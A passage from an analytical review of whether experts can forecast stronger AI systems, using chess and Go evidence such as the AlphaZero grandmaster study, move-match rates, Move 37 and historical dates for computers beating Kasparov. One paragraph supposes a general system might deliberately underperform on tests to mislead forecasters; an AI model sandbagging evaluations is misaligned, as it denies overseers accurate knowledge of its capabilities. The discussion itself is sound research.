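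This argument is too strong for chess. A spectator who predicts a program's next move finds out within minutes whether the guess was right, however strong the program is. A fixed program may also behave very regularly. Checking an idea can also be easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein note that grandmasters who couldn't have found Kasparov's ideas themselves could see their merit when someone led them through the moves. Being outperformed by a system hurts experts' forecasts more when results come slowly and explanations are hard to check, as with a long-term business plan.

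Kahneman and Klein allow that simple formulas often do better than experts who lack good feedback. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better in 63, human judges did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas apply weak evidence consistently, while people given the same case twice may reach different conclusions. But a formula requires many similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it won't soon become obsolete. Trend lines have the same weakness, so doubts about expert intuition aren't enough to justify extrapolation.

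### Whether games and ciphers resemble anything else

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, raise a doubt about both approaches. They write that "calibration in one domain does not guarantee calibration in another", so a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given score by a given year and badly calibrated on when machines will match people across most work. They also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records, still disagreed with subject experts about AI risks after months of discussion. Language models drafted most of their report, and researchers checked it. The repeated spreadsheet error is a reason for caution about the report's factual claims, but the point about calibration doesn't depend on them.

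Chess may be a poor guide partly because its goal is fixed and known, while observers may have to infer the goal of a more general system. The event to forecast also becomes unclear, because a general system might write software at expert level and fail at elementary physical reasoning. Kahneman and Klein describe chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge, but a system working in the wider world will meet many.

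The famous cases are also a biased sample. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." People retell that forecast because it was so wrong. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts and 20 turn out badly wrong. If historians repeat half of the bad ones and one in sixteen of the others, readers will see ten failures and five successes. They will conclude that experts are usually wrong, even though the experts were right 80% of the time. The bias can also favour experts, if a field remembers those who were right and forgets those who were wrong.

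A third reason is that a general system might respond to the forecast. A chess program gains nothing by surprising its forecasters, but a system that understood them and had something to lose from a high score might deliberately do badly on a test. Its past results would mislead anyone who extrapolated from them. Foster and Vohra's randomised forecasts would be little help, because they need a long series of events with known outcomes.

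People already respond to forecasts about technology, and their response can make a forecast come true. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a target for the whole industry. Sarma and colleagues quote him as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Some of the regularity that trend forecasters rely on may therefore come from people working to keep the trend going, and it could disappear if they stopped or if somebody wanted the forecast to fail.

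The obvious reply is that only bounded cases have been resolved so far. Nobody can score a forecast of general human-level AI before it arrives, so without chess and ciphers there is no record at all. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging forecasters on their partial predictions along the way, and Grace and colleagues hoped that milestones due within ten years would provide such a test. Anyone who thinks chess is irrelevant also can't cite bad chess forecasts as proof that experts will misjudge AI.

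Experts' failures to predict a stronger system's moves in chess should be better evidence about other fields than their successes. Chess gives forecasters clear rules, a known goal and immediate feedback. Experts who fail even with those advantages will probably do no better without them, and experts who succeed may depend on them. The cause of an error may also apply across fields, even if the size of the error differs. For example, a lack of feedback can mislead a cryptographer and an AI researcher in the same way, even if one is wrong by five years and the other by fifty.

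### Where the views part

| Disputed point | Trust in trends | Trust in feedback | Doubt about bounded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people predict single choices? | Trends give success rates, but don't identify the choice | Yes, with practice on a stable system | Perhaps in games, with little bearing elsewhere |
| Do date forecasts err in one direction? | Errors should fall on both sides of a sound trend | Errors persist, in no fixed direction | Past direction is a poor guide |
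| Is confidence in a stronger system's success justified? | Yes, where ratings measure the lead | Yes, after enough results | Only if its goal is known |
| Does the ability gap itself cause errors? | Mostly no | Partly, by removing ways to check | It may, if the system exploits it |

For single choices, the test is whether people beat a simple baseline at predicting the system's move when the best move isn't obvious. If they improve when they see the answer after each guess, that favours the feedback view. If practice barely helps and accuracy falls steadily as the system gets stronger, the skill gap between people and the system is the more likely explanation.

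It is easy to misjudge whether experts' dates tend to be too early or too late. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI that had already failed. All had named dates that were too early, because nobody can show that a date is too late until the event has happened. A fair count needs events that have happened and the forecasts made before them, including forecasts whose dates passed before the event. The trend view gains support if experts missed such events by years while trends drawn at the time came close, and loses support if those trends stopped holding near human level. The feedback view gains support if experts' errors shrink on questions that resolve every few months but stay large on questions that take decades.

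Under Vingean uncertainty, experts can't predict a stronger system's exact actions but can be confident that it will succeed. Match results can test only that confidence. If ratings gave calibrated forecasts from a program's first serious matches, experts needed only measurement to predict its results. If experts became accurate only after watching the program play for some time, they needed that feedback. Those who doubt that bounded cases like chess tell us much about broader AI systems would have the strongest support if methods that worked in chess failed on those systems despite equally good data, especially where the system's goal was unclear.

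Tetlock's political experts forecast badly even though they weren't forecasting a system that outperformed them, so poor forecasts alone don't show that being outperformed by a system causes the errors. A better test would compare how well forecasters of different strength predict the same program. If grandmasters predict its moves much better than club players but do no better on dates, the gap in ability affects predictions of moves, and something else causes the errors in dates. Comparing forecasts about a fixed program with forecasts about one that changes every few months would then help show how much of the remaining error comes from the speed of change.

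## Predicting the moves of stronger chess and Go programs

An ideal test of choice forecasts would ask players of different strengths how likely a stronger program was to play each legal move in the same positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close. It compared the moves of four grandmasters with those of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It aimed to find out whether people could learn new ideas from the program, but the results also show how often AlphaZero's moves matched those of some of the best human players.

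### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions where they preferred different moves. A 75-point lead gives an expected score of only 0.61, so the versions were close in strength. Where they disagreed, the better move probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Within these positions, the researchers looked for "concepts", meaning patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped a much earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the moves. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because the patterns did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones. People were therefore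 especially likely to miss the program's move in the resulting puzzles.

The four grandmasters had ratings between 2600 and 2800. In the first phase, each chose a move in 12 or 16 puzzles. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. They asked the players to summarise their thinking, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

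In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened Black's king, which justified a queen sacrifice a few moves later that would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster's answer was counted as wrong, even though it put the bishop on the right square.

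*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives the number of puzzles each player solved. The 95% ranges below are Wilson intervals calculated from those counts, treating each puzzle as an independent trial.

| Grandmaster | Matches before seeing AlphaZero's lines | 95% range | Matches after | 95% range |
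|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0–24% | 5 of 12 (42%) | 19–68% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 14–61% | 7 of 12 (58%) | 32–81% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9–53% | 5 of 12 (42%) | 19–68% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 18–61% | 7 of 15 (47%) | 25–70% |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 15–38% | 24 of 51 (47%) | 34–60% |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final result as 44%, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles better. This discrepancy is too small to matter here.

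Even before they saw any of AlphaZero's answers, the grandmasters did much better than chance. They matched the program's move in 13 of 52 puzzles, although the positions were chosen because that move was hard to find. With about 30 legal moves in a position, random guesses would match only one or two.

The evidence that they improved is weaker. Together, they gained 22 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 40. Only the first grandmaster's improvement is unlikely to be luck alone. If the five correct answers had been spread at random among the 24 puzzles, all five would have been in the second dozen about 2% of the time. The others gained three, two and one puzzles, which could easily be chance. All four improved, but that would happen up to one time in 16 even if the lessons had no effect.

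Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept over 13 concepts, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Any set of whole-number changes that fits those counts and the average has a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that the published figure implies.

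The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, though they argue that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. The results therefore only mildly support the view that experts can learn to predict a stronger system if they get clear feedback.

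Grandmasters might also have answered differently if they had been asked which move AlphaZero would play. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one example, White has a promising attack on the king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Someone familiar with its style might predict the retreat but still prefer the capture in their own games. The study may therefore understate how well grandmasters could forecast AlphaZero's moves.

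The players also didn't give probabilities, so the study can't show whether they were calibrated. It counts every wrong pick as a miss, whether the player thought AlphaZero's move had a 45% chance or a 1% chance. A player who gives two moves 45% each and picks the wrong one has still made a reasonable forecast, with a logarithmic score of 1.2 bits (lower is better), compared with 6.6 bits for a player who gave AlphaZero's move 1%.

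### Agreement in ordinary games

Most positions in ordinary games are easier than the AlphaZero puzzles. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured how often tournament players chose the same move as Rybka 3, the top-rated chess program from 2007 to 2010. This is the *move-match rate*, the share of positions in which a player picks the same move as a given program. They grouped games by rating and used only those in which both opponents were at nearly the same level. They left out the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The rates for games played from 2006 to 2009 were:

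| Players' Elo rating | Move-match rate with Rybka 3 |
|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% |
| 1800 | 45.4% |
| 2000 | 46.1% |
| 2200 | 48.3% |
| 2400 | 51.8% |
| 2600 | 54.2% |
| 2700 | 56.3% |

The rate at which players match Rybka's moves rises steadily with rating, but not by much. By the Elo formula, a 2700 player should score 99.8% against a 1600 player, yet the 2700 player matches Rybka only 13 percentage points more often. The stronger player's advantage must therefore come mostly from a small share of the moves, or from how bad the weaker player's moves are when they differ from Rybka's.

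These rates also suggest that a program's moves are hard to predict only partly because it is stronger. Regan and Haworth limited how far ahead Rybka searched, and estimated that it then played at a rating of about 2650 to 2700. Players rated 2700 were roughly as strong, but they still chose a different move 44% of the time. Players rated 1600, who were far weaker, did so 57% of the time. If both groups faced equally difficult positions, about three-quarters of the weaker players' mismatches would have remained even with no gap in strength. This is only a rough estimate because the groups played different games.

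Players often disagree because a position has several good moves. If a program rates five moves almost equally and all the others much lower, Regan and Haworth expect players to choose each of the five about 20% of the time. When one move is clearly best, such as the only way to escape check, many more players choose it.

Regan and Haworth built a model that gives a probability for every legal move. It starts from δ, the amount by which a move falls short of the best one. This is measured in pawns and scaled so that differences count for less when one side is far ahead. Each move gets a weight

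y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

where *s* is smaller for players who notice small differences between moves, and *c* reflects how consistently they avoid worse ones. The best move has a weight of 1. If its probability is p₀, each other move has probability p₀^(1/y), and p₀ takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a level position has only two moves worth considering. If they are equally good, the model gives each a 50% chance of being played, whatever the player's rating. If the second is 0.35 of a pawn worse, the fitted values give the best move about an 80% chance for a 2700 player and 71% for a 1600 player. That 0.35-pawn difference raises the stronger player's match rate by about 30 percentage points, while the 1,100-point difference in rating accounts for only about nine.

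Games with many clear best moves can therefore produce high match rates without exceptional play. *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess* (Regan, 2014) applies the model to cheating, where investigators need to know how much agreement with a computer is suspicious. In an initial screening of games from Paris in 1858, the American master Paul Morphy, who had no computer, matched on 67.8% of 121 moves, well above the rate for modern 2700 players. The model predicts that even a 2350 player would match almost 60% of the time in those positions, compared with 50–52% for players of about that rating in the tournament games. A fuller analysis also lowered Morphy's figure, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

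Regan also notes that people and programs tend to differ on moves whose value becomes clear only in a deeper search. A program looks one move ahead, then two, then three, revising its ratings each time. Some moves look good at first but turn out to be traps, while others look poor but turn out to be strong. First appearances strongly affect people's choices but have little effect on computers'. Even when the program eventually rates two moves as equal, players who choose one of them pick the one listed first 58% of the time, which Regan attributes to its better rating in the shallower searches. A strong program's move should therefore be hardest to predict when its advantages appear only many moves later, as with AlphaZero's queen retreat.

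### Programs that predict human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the chess site Lichess to test whether the best chess programs, which play better than people, are also good at predicting people's moves. They sorted the games by the players' Lichess ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and used about 500,000 positions from each rating band. They left out the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

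Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, chose the same move as the human player only 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched and on the players' rating. Limiting its search made it play worse but did not make it play more like a weak human. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every rating. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched the human player's move at most 46% of the time.

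McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then adapted Leela's design to build Maia, a program that predicts what a person will play. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million human games from one rating band. At best, Maia predicted 52.9% of moves correctly, and each version was most accurate for players rated at or near the level it was trained on. Letting Maia look ahead, which is essential to playing well, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Showing it the last six moves by each side raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

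Experience of the players it had to predict helped Maia, and similar experience may help people predict a stronger program's moves. A grandmaster who had studied thousands of AlphaZero's games might predict its moves much better than one who had seen a dozen. But Maia learned from far more games than any person could study, so its success doesn't show how much a human forecaster could learn.

The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the study chose the same move in only 47% of positions, so great strength alone does not let one program predict another's moves. Part of the reason, as in tournament games, is that positions often have several good moves. Maia and Leela both matched human players more often when the best move was much better than the second best.

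The version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players chose the same move as the strongest version of Leela in 63% of positions, although Leela matched the moves of real 1900-rated players at most 46% of the time. This is probably because Maia picks the move it predicts is most common among such players, which filters out many individual mistakes. The most popular move among many weaker players may therefore predict a stronger program's move better than a typical player's own choice does. Maia also shares its basic design with Leela, which may account for some of the agreement.

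### Move 37

The best-known case of experts failing to foresee a program's move comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where few professionals would have considered playing at that stage. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Schut and colleagues describe it as exceptionally strong and note that it also surprised Lee.

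Wired reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. The program based this estimate on what it had learned from human games. It played the move anyway because its own calculations favoured it. Nobody at the time is known to have estimated the probability that AlphaGo would choose it.

By this estimate, a spectator who expected AlphaGo to play like a human professional would have given the move a probability of one in 10,000, which scores 13.3 bits (lower is better). About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a spectator who gave them all equal probability would have scored 8.3 bits. On this one move, knowing how professionals play would have led to a worse forecast than knowing only the rules.

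Over a whole game, the comparison could easily reverse. If the spectator's forecasts averaged 3 bits on AlphaGo's other hundred or so moves, the miss on move 37 would raise the average by only about 0.1 bits, and forecasts based on human play would still be far better than equal probabilities. Measuring how predictable AlphaGo was would require scoring such forecasts on all of its moves.

As with RandomBlue, a surprising move can come from the weaker side. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that helped him win, and Wired reported that AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human finding it at one in 10,000.

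## Forecasting when computers would beat the world chess champion

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. It won two games, lost one and drew three, as the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) reported. People had been predicting when this would happen since the 1950s, while the best humans still played better than any program. Their predictions therefore test whether people can foresee a program overtaking humans, which is a separate skill from forecasting a program that is already ahead.

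### Early optimists and a sceptic

In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list post, quotes the passage and suggests that Deep Blue arguably fulfilled the prediction 39 years later. Crocker (1997), in *Re*, replied that this was too generous, because IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and the machine would probably have failed in the championship's qualifying rounds.

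The exception about the rules makes the forecast hard to score. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a discussion on a Usenet chess forum, Phelps and Whitley (1993) mention that FIDE, the World Chess Federation, did not let computers hold titles. Simon and Newell could therefore claim that the exception applied. If they meant that a program would be able to beat the champion by 1968, they were 29 years too early.

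David Levy, who won the Scottish championship in 1968, thought such forecasts were nonsense. He told Newborn (2006) about his bet in *Oral History of David Levy*. At a party in Edinburgh in 1968, he beat the AI researcher John McCarthy at chess, and McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, at a time when he earned £895 a year. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. The AI researcher Seymour Papert and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later joined for £250 each, although Papert had first wanted to bet on five years. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake, which brought the total to £1,250.

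Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Northwestern University's program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½. No program beat him in a match until late 1989, 11 years later, when Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, won 4–0. The four people who bet against him worked on AI, and at even stakes their bets made sense only if they thought the computer more likely than not to succeed by the deadline.

Levy's win is weak evidence that he had better foresight than they did, because his doubts about machines held up over ten years but not over thirty. In 1973 he wrote that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes this alongside a 1979 interview, by which time he was certain that a computer would one day be champion.

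Levy remained cautious about dates. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) predicted that a program would win one tournament game against a grandmaster within ten years, and one did so in four. In the same year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human.

### The dates and their errors

Kasparov's own forecasts failed quickly. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that when a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied, "No way." Their machine, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. After beating Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989, Kasparov said in the Los Angeles Times' *Beating the Computer at CHESS* that he didn't think any computer would beat the world's best player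 before the end of the century.

In *Computer slayer*, Keene (1989) reported that Hans Berliner, who developed the rival machine Hitech, expected computers to outplay the world champion within four years. Hsu and colleagues thought their next machine might do it as soon as 1992.

Ray Kurzweil may also have made a good forecast. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* credits his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, with predicting that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. But the newspaper published this in 1999, when a writer could easily have made a looser forecast sound more exact, so it is weaker evidence than a quotation from before the match.

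| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Computer champion by 1968 | 29 years early |
| McCarthy, betting against Levy | 1968 | Program beats Levy by 1978 | 11 years early |
| Levy | 1973 | Computer champion is science fiction | No date; it took 24 years |
| Levy's rating curve | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Berliner | 1989 | By 1993 | 4 years early |
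| Survey of 43 people, median | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Survey of 43 people, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Kasparov | 1989 | Not before the century ends | More than 3 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | 5 years early |
| Kurzweil, as reported in 1999 | 1990 | By 1998 | Met, with a year to spare |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

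The errors are in calendar years and treat each forecast as a single date unless it only set a deadline. They make the later forecasters look more skilful than they were, because forecasts over shorter periods tend to be wrong by fewer years. Simon and Newell expected the win to take ten years, and it took 39, about four times as long. Hsu and colleagues expected it to take about two years, and it took nearly seven, which is not much better in proportion. Levy's curve implied eight years, and it took eleven.

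### Forty-three answers in Edmonton

The best record of opinion comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players were asked in what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn's *How Computers Play Chess* (1991) lists their answers, which Jay Whitley summarised on Usenet in 1993. The mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005, and Whitley estimated the median at about 2000.

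He also named five of the respondents:

| Respondent | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | 3 years late |
| David Levy | 2014 | 17 years late |
| David Cahlander | Never | Unlimited |

The respondents had unusually good information. The Chess Programming Wiki records that 24 teams from nine countries took part and that Deep Thought won all five of its games. Although the respondents could observe the strongest program in the world, their forecasts differed by at least twenty years.

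If Whitley's median is right, at least half of the forecasters named 2000 or later, which was too late. The mean is five years later than the median because a few distant dates pull it up. It would be even later if it could include answers of "never", which have no year to average. The median can include them because "never" counts as later than 2000.

Nobody gave a probability, so an answer of 2000 might mean an even chance by that year, the most likely year, or a year by which the respondent felt sure it would happen. The forecast errors also depend on the result of one match. If Kasparov had won in 1997 and lost a rematch in 2000, the median forecast would have been exactly right and Hsu's would have been off by six years.

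### A game or a match

The question in the book doesn't say whether the program had to win one game or a whole match, but this changes each forecast's error by only a year. Deep Blue won the first game of its earlier match with Kasparov in February 1996, although it lost the match 4–2. If one game was enough, Hsu was two years early and the median was four years late.

The ambiguity matters much more for what the respondents believed. When Whitley put the question to the Usenet forum, several people gave two dates. Don Wedding said 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Roy Eassa said 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin accepted 1996 for a game but thought a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one after losing a game to a machine that was still improving. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the computer scientist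 Tony Marsland allowed ten years for an informal game and 25 for a 12-game match. An answer of 2000 in the survey could therefore have come from someone who thought a match was decades away.

Hyatt, who had answered the survey, said he had understood the question to mean a match for the championship. He thought the best programs of 1993 were only 200 to 300 rating points below Kasparov and would probably win at least one game in twenty against him. The Elo formula supports this estimate, since it gives a player rated 250 points lower an expected score of 0.19 per game. If that came from winning 10% of games and drawing 18%, the chance of at least one win in twenty games would be 88%. A champion played few games against computers, and the date of his first loss to one therefore depended heavily on how many he played.

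A player can also win a match without being the better player. Levy told Newborn that Kasparov was still slightly the better player in 1997, and a grandmaster who later prepared for a match against the program Deep Fritz says the same in an extract published by Chess Tigers. According to Levy, Kasparov resigned the second game in a drawn position. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. If overtaking means becoming the better player, computers probably overtook the champion somewhat after 1997, which would make the late forecasts more accurate and the early ones less accurate.

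### Why Hyatt moved his date

Robert Hyatt had written Cray Blitz, which won the world computer championship in 1983 and 1986. In March 1993, four years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he told the Usenet forum that he no longer believed his earlier forecast of 2000. He now suspected a computer might beat the world champion between 2010 and 2020.

His reason was the isolated passed pawn. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way and may advance to become a queen, but an isolated one also has no friendly pawns on the files beside it to defend it. Such a pawn may win the game or be lost, and a person can usually tell which from how easily each side's pieces could regroup around it. A program had to search through all that regrouping, which took more moves than it could look ahead. Two weeks earlier, Hyatt's program had created such a pawn, rated its position highly, tied up its pieces defending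 the pawn and barely managed a draw. He had seen a similar problem in a program that kept a rook on the seventh rank, normally a good place for it, when there was nothing there to attack.

Nothing in the later record suggests that Hyatt misread the weakness. His mistake was to treat it as an obstacle that programmers had to remove before a program could win, without estimating how much it would affect results. Suppose a program otherwise equal to the champion lost half a point to this problem in one game out of ten. By the Elo formula, it would be about 35 rating points weaker. Hsu and colleagues reported that searching one *ply* deeper (one more move by one side) had added about 200 points, and that each extra ply required examining about six times as many positions. At that rate, a computer about 40% faster would make up for the misjudged pawns. Even if an opponent could exploit them in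 every second game, one extra ply would roughly make up for the loss.

Levy's matches followed the same pattern. He beat programs in 1978 and 1984 with slow manoeuvres whose purpose was too far ahead for their search to find. Deep Thought still had this weakness in 1989, and Levy reached a very good position in the first game, but he lost because the program calculated too well once the play became tactical.

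IBM's programmers could also work on the weakness. Levy had heard before the 1997 match that visiting grandmasters were helping to put much more chess knowledge into Deep Blue. In the second game, Deep Blue played a slow, strategic position so well that Kasparov suspected a human had intervened. Hyatt had written that the program's tactics would become nearly overwhelming if it could search 14 plies, but he doubted that it would get there. His forecast date depended more on that hardware question than on his knowledge of pawn play.

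Paul Hsieh, another contributor to the forum, predicted the date much more accurately than Hyatt, but his reasoning was worse. He guessed 1996 or so, which was a year early, and offered to bet that the winner would not be Deep Blue or its predecessor, Deep Thought, because Deep Thought played like "just a machine". He thought a program with a better feel for the game would win once someone gave it faster hardware.

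### Ratings against judgement

Levy, a sceptic, tried a different method in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). He plotted the ratings that programs had earned against people, fitted a straight line and extended it to the champion's level. Whitley, summarising the book, gave the resulting forecast as 1994. In 2005 Levy remembered it as 1997 and called it "spot on". Whitley's date is safer because he wrote four years before the 1997 match, so the result could not have influenced his account.

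Levy's line missed by three years. His personal answer to the survey, given three years after he drew the line, missed by 17. He told Newborn that he had doubted Deep Blue's chances even in 1997, because years of hearing people predict progress too early had "conditioned" him. Those failed predictions made him distrust optimists, and he seems to have distrusted his own graph as well. The survey median also missed by three years, but in the opposite direction from the line.

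Whether the line deserves credit depends on how easily someone could have drawn a different one. Levy's 1984 article puts the best programs just above 1600 in 1974 and Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, at 2203 in September 1983. Hsu and colleagues date the first program of average tournament strength, which they put at about 1500, to 1966, and give Deep Thought 2552 in mid-1990. Their figures imply a peak rating for Kasparov of about 2900 on the American scale. Simple lines through pairs of these points give very different dates:

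| Points joined | Gain per year | Line reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 and 1974 | 12 | About 2080 |
| 1974 and 1983 | 66 | 1994 |
| 1974 and 1990 | 60 | 1996 |
| 1983 and 1990 | 51 | 1997 |

Someone who trusted the curve in 1974 would have agreed with Levy that a computer champion was science fiction, because programs had barely improved for eight years. From 1983 onwards, every line in the table comes within three years of the actual date. Levy's success in 1986 therefore depended on drawing the line after progress had become regular, not on a lucky choice of points.

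The exact match in the last row means little, because the date moves from 1997 to 1995 if Deep Thought is rated 2600, close to its performance in recent games, instead of its official 2552. Levy puts the gap between American and international ratings at about 150 points, so confusing the two scales would shift a date by two or three years. Like the cost trends that Farmer and Lafond studied, the ratings gave a rough date at best. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, shows a steady climb from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, but he published it after the match. It also does not show the eight flat years, when a forecaster would have had most reason to give up on the trend.

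Hsu and colleagues extrapolated from computing speed instead. They planned to increase search speed from 750,000 positions a second to about a billion, more than a thousandfold. Each extra ply takes six times the work, so a thousandfold gain adds just under four plies. At 200 points per ply, that would add nearly 800 points to Deep Thought's rating of 2600. They therefore expected a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's best.

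The machine arrived years late and was far slower than planned. The 1997 version examined more than 100 million positions a second, and the same rule gives a rating of at least 3150 for that speed. A player rated 250 points above Kasparov should score about 4.8 out of 6 against him, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. Six games are too few to be sure, but the rule probably overstated how much extra speed improves play at the highest level.

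Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, also compared people's guesses with extrapolations from speed and from yearly gains in strength. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, a lower rating than the speed rule implies. His review starts with predictions from the previous two decades, so it leaves out Simon and Newell's forecast and his own remark about science fiction. This makes it a poor guide to whether experts generally expect machines too early or too late.

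### Builders and players

Kasparov was the strongest player to name a date, but his skill didn't make his forecast accurate. He was right that Deep Thought was primitive and that he could lead it into traps beyond its search, but he concluded that the best humans would always be able to do this. When he heard about the planned machine, he told Hsu and colleagues that it might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

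The people building that machine played chess far worse than it did. They expected success in 1992 or 1994, and Kasparov expected none before 2001, so both forecasts were off by about the same number of years. But the builders were right that a computer would win within the decade. They also knew how much faster the next machine was supposed to be, which Kasparov could only learn second-hand.

Other programmers did no better than the players. At the 1991 panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on game-playing programs, said that existing methods would be inadequate to win a match "for a long time to come". He thought it would still be easy to find positions a program couldn't handle, even if it ran a thousand times faster. Steven Edwards bet in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and won $50. He then bet his winnings, double or nothing,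 that a computer would reach the champion's level by the end of 1995, but Deep Blue still lost to Kasparov in February 1996.

It is also easy to overrate builders' confidence in hindsight, because Hsu's team succeeded. When Michie doubled his stake against Levy around 1974, he added a side bet that he would have helped to develop the winning program. Like Hsu's team, he had a plan and inside knowledge of it, but he lost. An outsider would have struggled to tell the two cases apart before the outcomes were known.

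Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that designers had to forecast their machines' strength on the human scale because the machines had few chances to play top humans. Ratings from games against weaker opponents gave designers regular feedback on their forecasts of strength, but not on their forecasts of when a machine would beat the champion. That date also depended on decisions such as IBM's to keep funding the project after losing in 1996 and Kasparov's to play again.

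## Forecasting match results before and after machines took the lead

Once a match has been arranged, its date and funding are settled, and the main unknown is how strong each side is. When Kasparov, Lee Sedol and four poker professionals faced machines, few people outside the laboratories knew how strong the machines had become, and most people whose predictions were recorded backed the humans. Programs are now so much stronger than people that the result of an ordinary game is hardly in doubt, but handicap games and opponents who look for flaws have still produced surprises.

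### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Before Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, the magazine Popular Science asked David Levy for a prediction. He said Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and "I'd stake my life on it," according to a biography of Levy on PaperBackSwap. Kasparov lost the first game and won the match 4–2. Levy picked the right winner but was far too sure of the margin, since the Elo formula predicts four points out of six for a player rated only 120 points higher. Kasparov later wrote that he had forecast 4–2 himself, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017), but he published that claim 21 years after the match.

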